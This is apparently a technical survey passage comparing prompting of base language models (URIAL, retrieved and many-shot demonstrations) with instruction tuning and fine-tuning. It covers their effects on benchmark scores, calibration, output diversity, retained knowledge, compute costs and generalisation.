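The odds are even after three demonstrations and nine to one in its favour after five. Repeating the same wording beside every demonstration makes no difference, because a repeated instruction counts as evidence only once. But if each demonstration has its own unfamiliar wording, and each wording makes the rival four times as likely, the odds become (3/4)ᴺ and get worse with every demonstration. The theory assumes that the model behaves roughly like an ideal reasoner on prompts it has never seen, which pretraining does not guarantee. The theory still gives users a reason to keep unusual terms consistent within a prompt.

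The part of the format explanation that has held up best is that much of the skill comes from pretraining, which now seems to include some of the skill of following a rule in the prompt. Yang and colleagues ran their test with made-up word endings on checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B's pretraining. At first, the nearest example influenced the answer more than the form the prompt requested. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, and accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. The final outcome depended on more than size, since the 12-billion-weight Pythia copied the nearest example while the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 applied the rule.

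When they further trained a 1.7-billion-weight model, passages that only defined a term and used it later did not help with the word endings. The exercises made from definitions raised the model's accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on TREC, a question-classification task, and by 3.7 points on a set of topics from Yahoo. The model did slightly worse on some reasoning tests that also depend on facts given in the prompt.

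## Prompting a base model: how close it comes, and what tuning removes

Hewitt and colleagues found that an untuned Llama 2 usually ranks the right answer to a request above the answer to some other request. A good enough prompt might therefore bring out those answers without tuning. In-context alignment is the attempt to make a base model behave like an assistant in this way, using a prompt of instructions and example answers while the model's weights stay fixed.

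Without such a prompt, a base model often fails in ways that have little to do with what it knows. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes four common failures. Asked "How should I store fresh basil?", a base model may repeat the question, add questions about parsley and mint, give more background about the basil, or answer incoherently or unhelpfully.

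### URIAL's fixed prompt

Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which goes unchanged before every request. It opens with a system text, adapted from the one for Llama 2's chat version, that sets up a conversation with a helpful, polite, honest and harmless AI assistant. It then gives three requests with answers. The requests are for types of renewable energy, a way for a detective to get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money.

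The researchers rewrote the answers in the style of a chatbot. The answers first address the question in a friendly way, then list numbered points where a list makes sense, and end with a short summary. The reply about the friend offers comfort, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

The emphasis on style came from a comparison of base and tuned models, token by token. Lin and colleagues let a tuned model answer a request q, always taking its most probable token. At each position t, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's answer so far, and looked up where the tuned model's next token oₜ stood in the base model's predictions:

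ηₜ = rank of oₜ under p_base( · | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Over 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens produced by the chat version of Llama 2 7B also ranked first in the base model, and another 14.5% ranked second or third. The remaining 7.8% were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the openings of apologies and refusals. The two models differed mostly near the start of an answer. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

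Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for LIMA's claim that tuning mainly teaches style, but the percentages overstate the case. At every position the base model continues an answer that the tuned model has begun, so its own errors never accumulate. An answer of 200 tokens would contain about 16 that the base model ranked fourth or lower, and the first of those may decide whether the base model answers at all. Ranks also hide differences in probability, since two models can agree on the most likely next word while one gives it 40% and the other 95%.

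The researchers tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 rated the answers to the ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the harmful ones for safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Request in a simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
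| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With unrestyled examples and no system text, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. Part of URIAL's gain is in safety, where the untuned model started at 1.57, but the model's helpfulness score also rose from 3.05 to 4.22, slightly above the chat version's 4.10. The GPT ratings may be biased toward the polite numbered lists this prompt encourages, although people comparing pairs of answers agreed with the ratings 87.8% of the time. Lin and colleagues still expect tuning to be necessary for areas such as coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

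### Demonstrations chosen for each request

Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, used different demonstrations for each request. From 9,716 user prompts paired with GPT-3.5 answers, a search program picked those most similar to the new request. About nine fitted into the 3,000 tokens allowed. GPT-4 then compared the resulting answers with those from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI instruct model, on LIMA's 300 test requests.

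| Model with 13 billion weights | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, no demonstrations | 11.4% |
| Llama 2, random demonstrations | 62.9% |
| Llama 2, retrieved demonstrations | 78.4% |
| Llama 2 chat version | 84.1% |
| First Llama, retrieved demonstrations | 36.7% |
| Guanaco (first Llama, tuned) | 76.9% |

Random demonstrations produced about three quarters of the gain. Han points out that the prompted Llama 2 slightly beat Guanaco, a model tuned on about 9,000 examples. But Guanaco was built on the first Llama, a weaker base. Prompting that base gave less than half of Guanaco's win rate, though its shorter context had room for only three demonstrations.

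Lin and colleagues tried retrieval from 800,000 examples with Llama 2 7B, and it scored 3.72, well below the fixed URIAL prompt. A consistent, polished style seems to matter more than a close match in subject. Retrieval can also make a model's refusals inconsistent. When asked for a brutal insult with swearing, Han's prompted models sometimes declined politely and sometimes complied. Han suspects this happened because the retrieved examples included both refusals and ordinary answers.

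### Where prompted models fall behind

URIAL looked less impressive when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench, an established benchmark (*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, 2024). MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
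|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

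The tuned version's average score over both turns was higher in all nine pairs. URIAL scored higher on the first turn with only two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. On average, URIAL scored 0.8 points lower on the first turn and 2.0 points lower on the second. Several of the tuned versions had also been through preference training, so the difference can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

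URIAL's three examples each stop after one reply, which partly explains why the prompted base models trail their tuned versions on the second turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended all three examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three new two-turn conversations to the original prompt instead raised it to 6.71. The same addition gave Mistral 7B v0.2 a score of 6.31. In both cases, the added conversations closed roughly half of the gap with the tuned model.

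The sampling settings also mattered. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied a repetition penalty, which makes words the model has already used less likely. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn when given only the question, close to its 6.99 with URIAL. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a hand-written rule against repetition helped a base model to answer. The tuned Mistral did about equally well under every setting, but the base model did much worse, even with URIAL, when Zhao and colleagues sampled from its full distribution, which gives poor continuations a fair amount of probability.

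Demonstrations for open-ended requests also need answers that match their questions. With six examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first turn. When the researchers moved each answer to the next question, the score fell to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got with no examples. Random labels had done much less harm in Min, Lyu and colleagues' classification tests. Removing the questions from the examples lowered the score only to 6.98, which parallels the results of tuning on answers alone.

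Zhao and colleagues then tried to close the gap with more demonstrations, drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality examples. First-turn scores rose until the prompt had about 20 or 30 demonstrations, then levelled off. Second-turn scores fell, probably because each demonstration had only one turn.

Choosing the examples carefully worked better. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the most useful, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. One chosen example raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and three raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. Since the search used MT-Bench scores, some of this gain may be specific to that test. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, one chosen example raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

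A prompted model sees only a few examples, whereas an official instruct model has gone through a whole training programme. For a closer comparison, Zhao and colleagues also tuned the base models on the same SkillMix examples they used as demonstrations. On the first turn, prompting and tuning were nearly equal for Mistral up to 50 examples, after which tuning continued to improve. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. On the second turn, tuning was better for both models, even though the examples contained only single turns. The tuned models apparently carried the behaviour into a longer conversation, while the prompted ones kept imitating the layout of the prompt.

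Tuning can help on narrower tasks too, even when the prompt includes many demonstrations. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) gave base and instruct versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen 32 retrieved examples each and asked them to classify online promotions for illegal goods and services. The instruct version did better in all three families.

### Calibration

Tuning makes sampling safer by concentrating probability on a few continuations. That is a disadvantage when someone needs the probabilities themselves. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence:

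ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 90% but only 70% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 60% and 60% are right. The ECE is half of 20 points plus half of zero, or 10 points.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruct versions of six recent models on MMLU. They calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of all four answer options. They ran each instruct model both with its chat template and with the base model's plain prompt, to separate the effect of the weights from that of the template.

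| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct with template | ECE, base | ECE, instruct with plain prompt | ECE, instruct with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
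| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Every instruct model was more accurate than its base version but less well calibrated. The change in weights added 13.1 points of calibration error on average, and the template added only 2.7 more.

A different prompt can restore some of the calibration lost in tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked instruct models how likely a given answer was to be correct, placing the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked for a rating. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points.

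The gap between base and instruct models is wider on harder questions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports calibration errors on MMLU-Pro of 2 to 7 points for seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 base models, and 33 to 66 points for their instruct versions.

These official instruct models went through several stages of training. To see what supervised tuning does alone, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral base models on Tulu 3's supervised data and nothing else. Calibration on MMLU still got worse. Standard training asks for a probability of 1 on every target token. Label smoothing, the remedy they tested, asks for slightly less. With a vocabulary of K tokens and a small rate β, the target for the right token becomes

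1 − β + β/K

and every other token gets β/K. This reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, though it helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights.

Supervised tuning may not have to damage calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that the next-token objective produces calibrated answers on questions like those in the training data, as long as the model can predict from the question how its own answers will be distributed. The argument covers pretraining and supervised tuning, but not preference tuning or reinforcement learning. MMLU's exam questions are unlike much of Tulu's data, so the theory is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result.

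Direct comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning harms calibration more than supervised tuning does. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left the models overconfident. The supervised models were much better calibrated, even on unfamiliar data. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made models even more confident in mathematics. But those models had calibration errors above 30 points on competition problems before that training, so good calibration on multiple-choice exams doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

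Ordinary benchmarks do little to discourage any of this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most of these benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes admits it doesn't know.

### Variety and randomness

Concentrated probabilities also make a model's answers more alike. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, by West and Potts, tests this with tasks that call for unpredictability. It compares the Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's instruct version and with models from three stages of the Tulu 3 recipe. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 far too often. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. Raising the sampling temperature didn't solve the problem, because much of the added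 randomness produced outputs that weren't valid numbers.

When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the base model repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance, most commonly with three repeats. All the tuned models most commonly produced no repeats, much as people avoid repeats when they try to look random.

The models also played two games against a program that could read their probabilities and choose the best reply. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the hiding place the model was most likely to pick. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the models with 70 billion weights.

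| Llama 3.1 70B | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Supervised and preference tuning | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Both, then reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruct version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised tuning accounted for about a third of the Tulu model's total loss in rock paper scissors and just over half in hide-and-seek. Preference tuning accounted for most of the rest, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed little.

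In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant, and it was their overall favourite on only one. Preference tuning rewards what people like, so it could easily favour pleasant poems over original ones.

The stage that removes most variety isn't always the same. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 7B through three training routes. On 15 tasks they sampled 16 answers to each prompt, turned each answer into a vector e representing its meaning, and calculated

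D = average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers

so identical answers score zero. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Route | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think (writes out its reasoning first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

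The Think model's supervised data came from just two teacher models, which probably explains the steep first drop. The instruct model's supervised tuning started from the Think model's weights after their supervised stage, and broader data then restored some of the variety that the Think data had removed. The instruct model's 38% therefore doesn't show what instruction tuning would have done to the base model directly.

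Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of the problems right and the finished Think model got 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop in variety remained in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a coding test. Variety can help when a user samples many answers and takes the most common one. With 16 samples, this method raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, but the base model still scored well below the Think model answering once.

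The same trade-off between quality and variety appears in fiction. Stories from the tuned models beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but they scored only about 0.20 for variety, compared with 0.54 for the base model. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone kept its variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

### Knowledge and skills

Instruction tuning could sharply lower older models' benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which tuning Llama 13B on Self-Instruct data cut its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3 and halved its score on a coding test. Tuning the same model on Super-NaturalInstructions cut its BIG-Bench Hard score from 36.9 to 2.8. The answers in that collection are mostly short, so the model may have stopped writing out the reasoning that BIG-Bench Hard tasks need. Forgotten knowledge is unlikely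 to explain such a large drop.

Lin and colleagues give an example that looks more like forgetting. Mistral 7B with the URIAL prompt correctly said that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the instruct version denied it. A single question doesn't show how common this is.

Newer models lose little or nothing on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models, and all of them improved on MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, Hu and colleagues found gains in three of seven models and losses in four. The largest loss was 2.6 points, for Gemma 3 12B. A model whose average barely changes may still have forgotten some answers while gaining others.

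Hu and colleagues also found that much of the loss is reversible. They blended the weights of each base model with those of its instruct version, in the simplest form as

θ = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_instruct

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5% as a base model and 29.1% as an instruct model. A blend of the two with λ = 0.7 scored 33.0%, and its calibration error was 6.5 points, compared with 32.0 for the instruct model. With only a few hundred questions, the differences in accuracy could be chance, but the improvement in calibration is far too large to be chance. However, blending can weaken safety training, and toxicity rose as the blends moved towards the base model.

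### Base models that have already seen instructions

The Olmo 3 and K2 base models had already trained on instruction data in a late stage often called mid-training, although all these comparisons treat the base model as untuned. Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains 100 billion tokens, according to Karouzos and colleagues, and follows 6 trillion tokens of pretraining. If instructions and answers made up 1% of that mix (an assumed share), that would be a billion tokens, about four times as many as in FLAN's entire tuning run.

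Such a base model should respond better to a plain request or a URIAL prompt than one trained only on web text. Comparing it with its instruct version will then understate what instruction data contributed overall, because the base model's score already includes some of the benefit. The comparison can also understate the losses, since any variety or calibration lost in mid-training is missing from both models.

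The base models' scores limit how large that hidden loss can be. Qwen3's two base versions had calibration errors of only about 4 points on MMLU, whatever their pretraining contained. Variety has no natural reference point comparable to zero calibration error, but Olmo 3's base model still had about three times as much variety as its finished instruct version.

Comparisons between generations are harder to interpret. If a 2026 base model answers questions that Llama 2 would only have repeated, the reason could be better pretraining or instruction data. Separating these causes would require training the same base model with and without instructions in its mid-training mix, then tuning both versions identically. None of the comparisons here included this experiment. The closest substitute is Hewitt and colleagues' test of the first OLMo, which suggests that a base model can follow instructions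 after tuning on answers alone, even without deliberate mid-training on instructions.

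## When to prompt and when to tune

Someone with a task, a model and some labelled examples can put the examples in the prompt or train the model on them. The insurer with ten thousand labelled claims faces this choice, while the developer with a base model has to decide whether to instruction-tune it. The costs involved in the two decisions differ enormously, but the same formula applies to both.

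### How many queries pay for a tuning run

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, estimate computing costs with a common rule of thumb. A decoder-only model with N weights performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it processes and about 6N for each token it trains on. Suppose a tuning run covers T tokens and afterwards saves P prompt tokens in every query. It has paid for itself after Q queries, where

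Q = 6NT / 2NP = 3T / P

Sixteen demonstrations of 100 tokens each add 1,600 tokens to every query, or 3,200N operations for a model with N parameters. FLAN's tuning run covered about 246 million tokens at 6N operations each. After roughly 460,000 queries, the demonstrations have used as much computation as the tuning run, whatever the size of the model. A small company might need years to send that many queries, but a widely used model reaches that number quickly because queries on every task count towards it.

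This figure depends on the tuned model doing as well without demonstrations as the untuned model does with them, which was not true of FLAN on every dataset, and on answers being of equal length. It also leaves out the work of labelling data and writing templates. Wei and colleagues kept their few-shot prompts under 960 tokens in total. With savings that small, the break-even point would be at least 768,000 queries.

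The insurer's break-even point comes much sooner. Suppose the labelled claims contain D tokens, and the insurer can either put all of them in every prompt or train on them for E passes. Then T is E × D and P is D, so

Q = 3E

Forty training passes over the data use as much computation as they save over 120 queries, however many claims there are. At that scale, the computation will probably cost less than the labor of setting up the training.

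Both calculations assume that the server reprocesses the demonstrations for every query, which is often unnecessary. In a decoder-only model, the keys and values for the demonstrations don't depend on the text after them, so a server can compute them once and store them. The demonstrations then take 3,200N operations in total rather than per query, and by this measure tuning always takes more operations than prompting.

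The rule of thumb ignores the memory that stored prompts take up and the computation needed for each new token to attend to them. Liu and colleagues calculate that 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each would need over 144 gigabytes for GPT-3 at full precision. At that rate, the 1,600 tokens in the example would need about 14 gigabytes. Caching also requires the same demonstrations in every prompt, so it doesn't suit methods such as Han's, which retrieve new ones for each request.

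Several queries can also share one prompt. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tests this by placing a batch of queries after a single set of demonstrations. The table uses an invented cache price and batch size to show how these arrangements change the developer's break-even point.

| How the server handles 1,600 demonstration tokens | Tokens charged to each query | Queries needed to match FLAN's tuning run |
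|---|---|---|
| Processes them for every query | 1,600 | 460,000 |
| Stores them, at a tenth of the normal cost per query | 160 | 4.6 million |
| Processes them once for every 50 queries | 32 | 23 million |
| Stores them, at no further cost | 0 | no break-even |

### A few dozen labelled examples

Cost only settles the matter if both methods are accurate enough. Liu and colleagues argue that tuning wins on accuracy too, even with 20 to 70 examples. Their recipe, T-Few, starts from T0 and leaves its 11 billion weights alone. Instead, it multiplies some of the vectors inside each layer, element by element, by a short vector l that training adjusts:

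x → l ⊙ x

Every element of l starts at 1, so the model initially behaves exactly like T0. The learned vectors for one task take up 4.2 megabytes, compared with 41.5 gigabytes for the whole model, and a server can handle queries for different tasks in the same batch. Training only a small number of added or selected weights, as this method does, is called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Of the methods Liu and colleagues tried on the 3-billion-weight T0, theirs was the only one that beat training all the weights.

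T-Few also adds two terms to the usual loss. One lowers the probability of wrong answers, and the other compares answers by their average log-probability per token, as many tests do. T-Few uses the same settings for every task, because someone with 50 examples can't spare many for choosing settings.

The table shows median accuracy on nine datasets that T0 was not trained on. The last column gives the computation per query relative to T-Few's.

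| Method | Weights | Use of the labelled examples | Accuracy | Relative cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 11 billion | training | 72.4 | 1 |
| T0 | 11 billion | none | 66.9 | 1 |
| T5 before instruction tuning | 11 billion | in the prompt | 49.6 | 40 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | in the prompt | 57.2 | 50 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | in the prompt | 60.3 | 90 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | in the prompt | 66.6 | 1,300 |

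Training T-Few on one dataset took about half an hour on a single processor and used as much computation as 20 few-shot queries to the largest GPT-3. Caching would cut GPT-3's computation per query by a factor of about 41, but GPT-3 would still use around 30 times as much as T-Few.

The accuracy figures don't show that training a model on examples works better than prompting the same model with them. T0 with no examples already matched the largest GPT-3 with dozens, so nearly all of T-Few's 5.8-point lead over GPT-3 comes from tuning T0 on the specific task. Liu and colleagues did try prompting T0 with demonstrations, which lowered its accuracy. But T0's instruction tuning included no demonstrations, and an instruction-tuned model trained with them would have been a stronger baseline.

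T-Few also did well on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and hidden test labels. It scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for the human baseline and 62.7% for GPT-3.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared prompting and tuning on the same models, using seven sizes of OPT, Meta's family of base models. They gave both methods the same 16 examples and repeated each test with ten sets of examples. On ordinary test items from RTE and MNLI, the two methods did about equally well.

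They also used HANS, a test made to catch models that judge entailment by shared words. "Marta paid the neighbour" and "The neighbour paid Marta" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. Earlier studies had found that prompted models do better than tuned ones on such items, but those studies had usually compared a very large prompted model with a small tuned one. The table shows tuning's advantage on HANS, in percentage points, with the same OPT model used for both methods.

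| OPT model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion weights | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The last row of the table doesn't support Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that tuning beats prompting in their largest model. For the table, they chose when to stop training by accuracy on ordinary items. Tuning came out ahead at 30 billion weights when they chose by accuracy on HANS itself. They found that 50 labelled HANS items were enough to choose well, but someone with only 16 examples doesn't have 50 more of a kind the model hasn't seen. In another comparison, on RTE, they used ordinary items to choose the stopping point, and tuning led by 8 and 6 points in the two largest Pythia models.

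Results also varied widely with the choice of examples under either method. On a paraphrase task, only 10 of 70 tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer. At this scale, a difference of a few points between one prompt and one tuning run is weak evidence that either method is better.

Prompting can beat fine-tuning when its examples are well chosen. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) describes a method that chooses which items to label and then retrieves suitable ones for each prompt. Prompting with these examples beat fine-tuning on all three tasks compared, and the accuracy of prompting usually levelled off at 100 or 300 labelled items. Careful selection didn't help fine-tuning. The prompted models included Codex and a 175-billion-weight OPT, so their size may account for part of the result. Still, someone who can afford only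 a few dozen labels should think about which items to label before choosing a method.

### Hundreds of examples in the prompt

Short context windows used to be a strong reason to tune. OPT's window of 2,048 tokens couldn't hold 32 RTE examples. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, accepts a million tokens. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave it up to 8,192 examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* and found large gains over few-shot prompts on a wide range of tasks.

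Translation into languages with little training data improved almost steadily as examples were added to the prompt. With 997 sentence pairs, about 85,000 tokens, the model beat the best published scores for translating English into Bemba and Kurdish, one of which was Google Translate's. On a planning task about moving packages by truck and plane, a newer version of Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 42% to 62% with more examples.

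More examples didn't always help. Scores on XSum, a news-summarisation dataset, rose until the prompt held 50 examples and then fell, and the model sometimes invented dates. Accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at about 125 examples when the prompt contained human-written solutions. Accuracy on GPQA's science questions was lower with 250 examples than with 125. Long prompts therefore require some labelled items for testing, as tuning does. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples on nine of ten datasets, while GPT-4o's gains were less stable.

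Worked solutions take a lot of effort to write, so Agarwal and colleagues had the model produce them. They sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those with the correct final answer. On eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, prompts built this way raised the average score to 83%, from 72.1% with three human-written solutions. Prompts containing only problems, without solutions, raised it to 77.1%. A model can hardly learn a new method from problems alone, so these prompts probably help it recognise the kind of task.

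Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many-shot prompting can match fine-tuning. But for summarisation they compared Gemini with PEGASUS and mT5, two older specialised models, so their results reveal little about what tuning Gemini itself would achieve. In a closer comparison using Mistral, He and colleagues found that long prompts nearly matched fine-tuning of the same base model, but the model had first been trained on such prompts.

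Later work shows that long prompts are less dependable for reasoning. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested eight models with up to 128 worked solutions. Adding demonstrations steadily improved results on classification tasks, but on mathematics and detective stories, models that answer without an extended reasoning stage had unstable results and often got worse. Even Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights lost accuracy on mathematics.

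Models trained to reason at length did benefit from more demonstrations. Going from 16 to 128 raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems from 66.18% to 73.07% and shortened its reasoning by about a quarter. With its reasoning mode switched off, the same model scored only 65.76% with 128 demonstrations.

Chung and colleagues also found that the common practice of retrieving the most similar questions helped on Banking77 but hurt in mathematics, where two problems can look alike and need different methods. As the number of demonstrations grew, their order mattered more on reasoning tasks but less in classification. Arranging 64 solutions so that each leads smoothly to the next added up to 5.42 points on one mathematics task. These experiments didn't include tuning, so they help a user decide how far to trust a long prompt but not whether tuning would do better.

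### What carries over to new questions

Most of these comparisons use test items similar to the examples. A user may also want the model to handle a changed version of the task or draw conclusions from what it has learned, and the results for these uses seem to conflict.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, blame uneven experiments for much of the disagreement. Some studies compared models of different sizes or gave one method more examples. Others trained for only one pass over the data, which is too little for a fair test of tuning. When studies use real datasets, the items may also have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

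Their own test uses artificial languages. A grammar generates strings of digits by rules such as "replace this symbol with 9 8 7 or with 8 7, each half the time". The model gets sample strings, either in its prompt or as training data, with no instruction. It has learned the language if it gives valid strings a higher probability than strings with one digit added, removed or changed. The score is the AUC-ROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers tested 18 base models with up to 13 billion weights, and used the best number of training passes or prompt repetitions for each.

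After training on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied much more, with averages from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen when the prompt held up to 32 strings. Larger or newer models weren't always better at this, and Mistral's 7-billion-weight model beat its 12-billion-weight one. With the same number of strings, tuning usually did better than prompting, though prompting came close in three of the models with about 7 billion weights. Prompting also did worse when the researchers replaced the digits with tokens the model had rarely met in pretraining.

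Tuning lost its lead when Ghosh and colleagues altered between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the new languages without further examples. The two methods scored almost the same, and neither did well except on the language with one altered rule. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend prompting for such cases because it leaves the model's general abilities intact. On MNLI and HANS, they found the same advantage for tuning as Mosbach and colleagues, but suspect it has to do with flaws in natural datasets.

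Teaching a model facts is different from teaching it patterns. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information either in its prompt or as training data. One of their datasets, taken from earlier work, describes invented celebrities. The model might be told that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" and then asked to pick the director's name from four options.

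The model answered nearly every question correctly when its prompt contained the whole dataset, but got nearly all of them wrong after training on it, although guessing would have scored 25%. Whatever the question, the tuned model picked other celebrities' names that had come at the end of training sentences. Researchers call this failure to use a fact in the opposite direction the reversal curse.

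Other tests gave smaller differences. In one, the researchers made up names for 110 categories, arranged them in a hierarchy with facts modeled on ones like "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", and spread these facts over 2,200 short articles. Prompting beat tuning on reversed facts and on conclusions that combine two facts, even though the prompt held only an eighth of the articles. But this time the tuned model did better than chance on reversals, probably because it could also work out the answer from related facts. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly.

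Lampinen and colleagues improved tuning by first having a model write out what follows from the training data. The model rephrased and reversed single sentences, and it drew conclusions from each article with the rest of the dataset in its prompt. Tuning on the original text plus these additions matched prompting on the celebrity test and often beat it on the hierarchy test. The model still makes the inferences from a prompt, but only once, before training, instead of at every query.

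Most of these results come from one model. A smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with plain tuning on some tests, including the combined conclusions. Made-up words may also make long prompts less effective, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense clearly lowered prompting's score.

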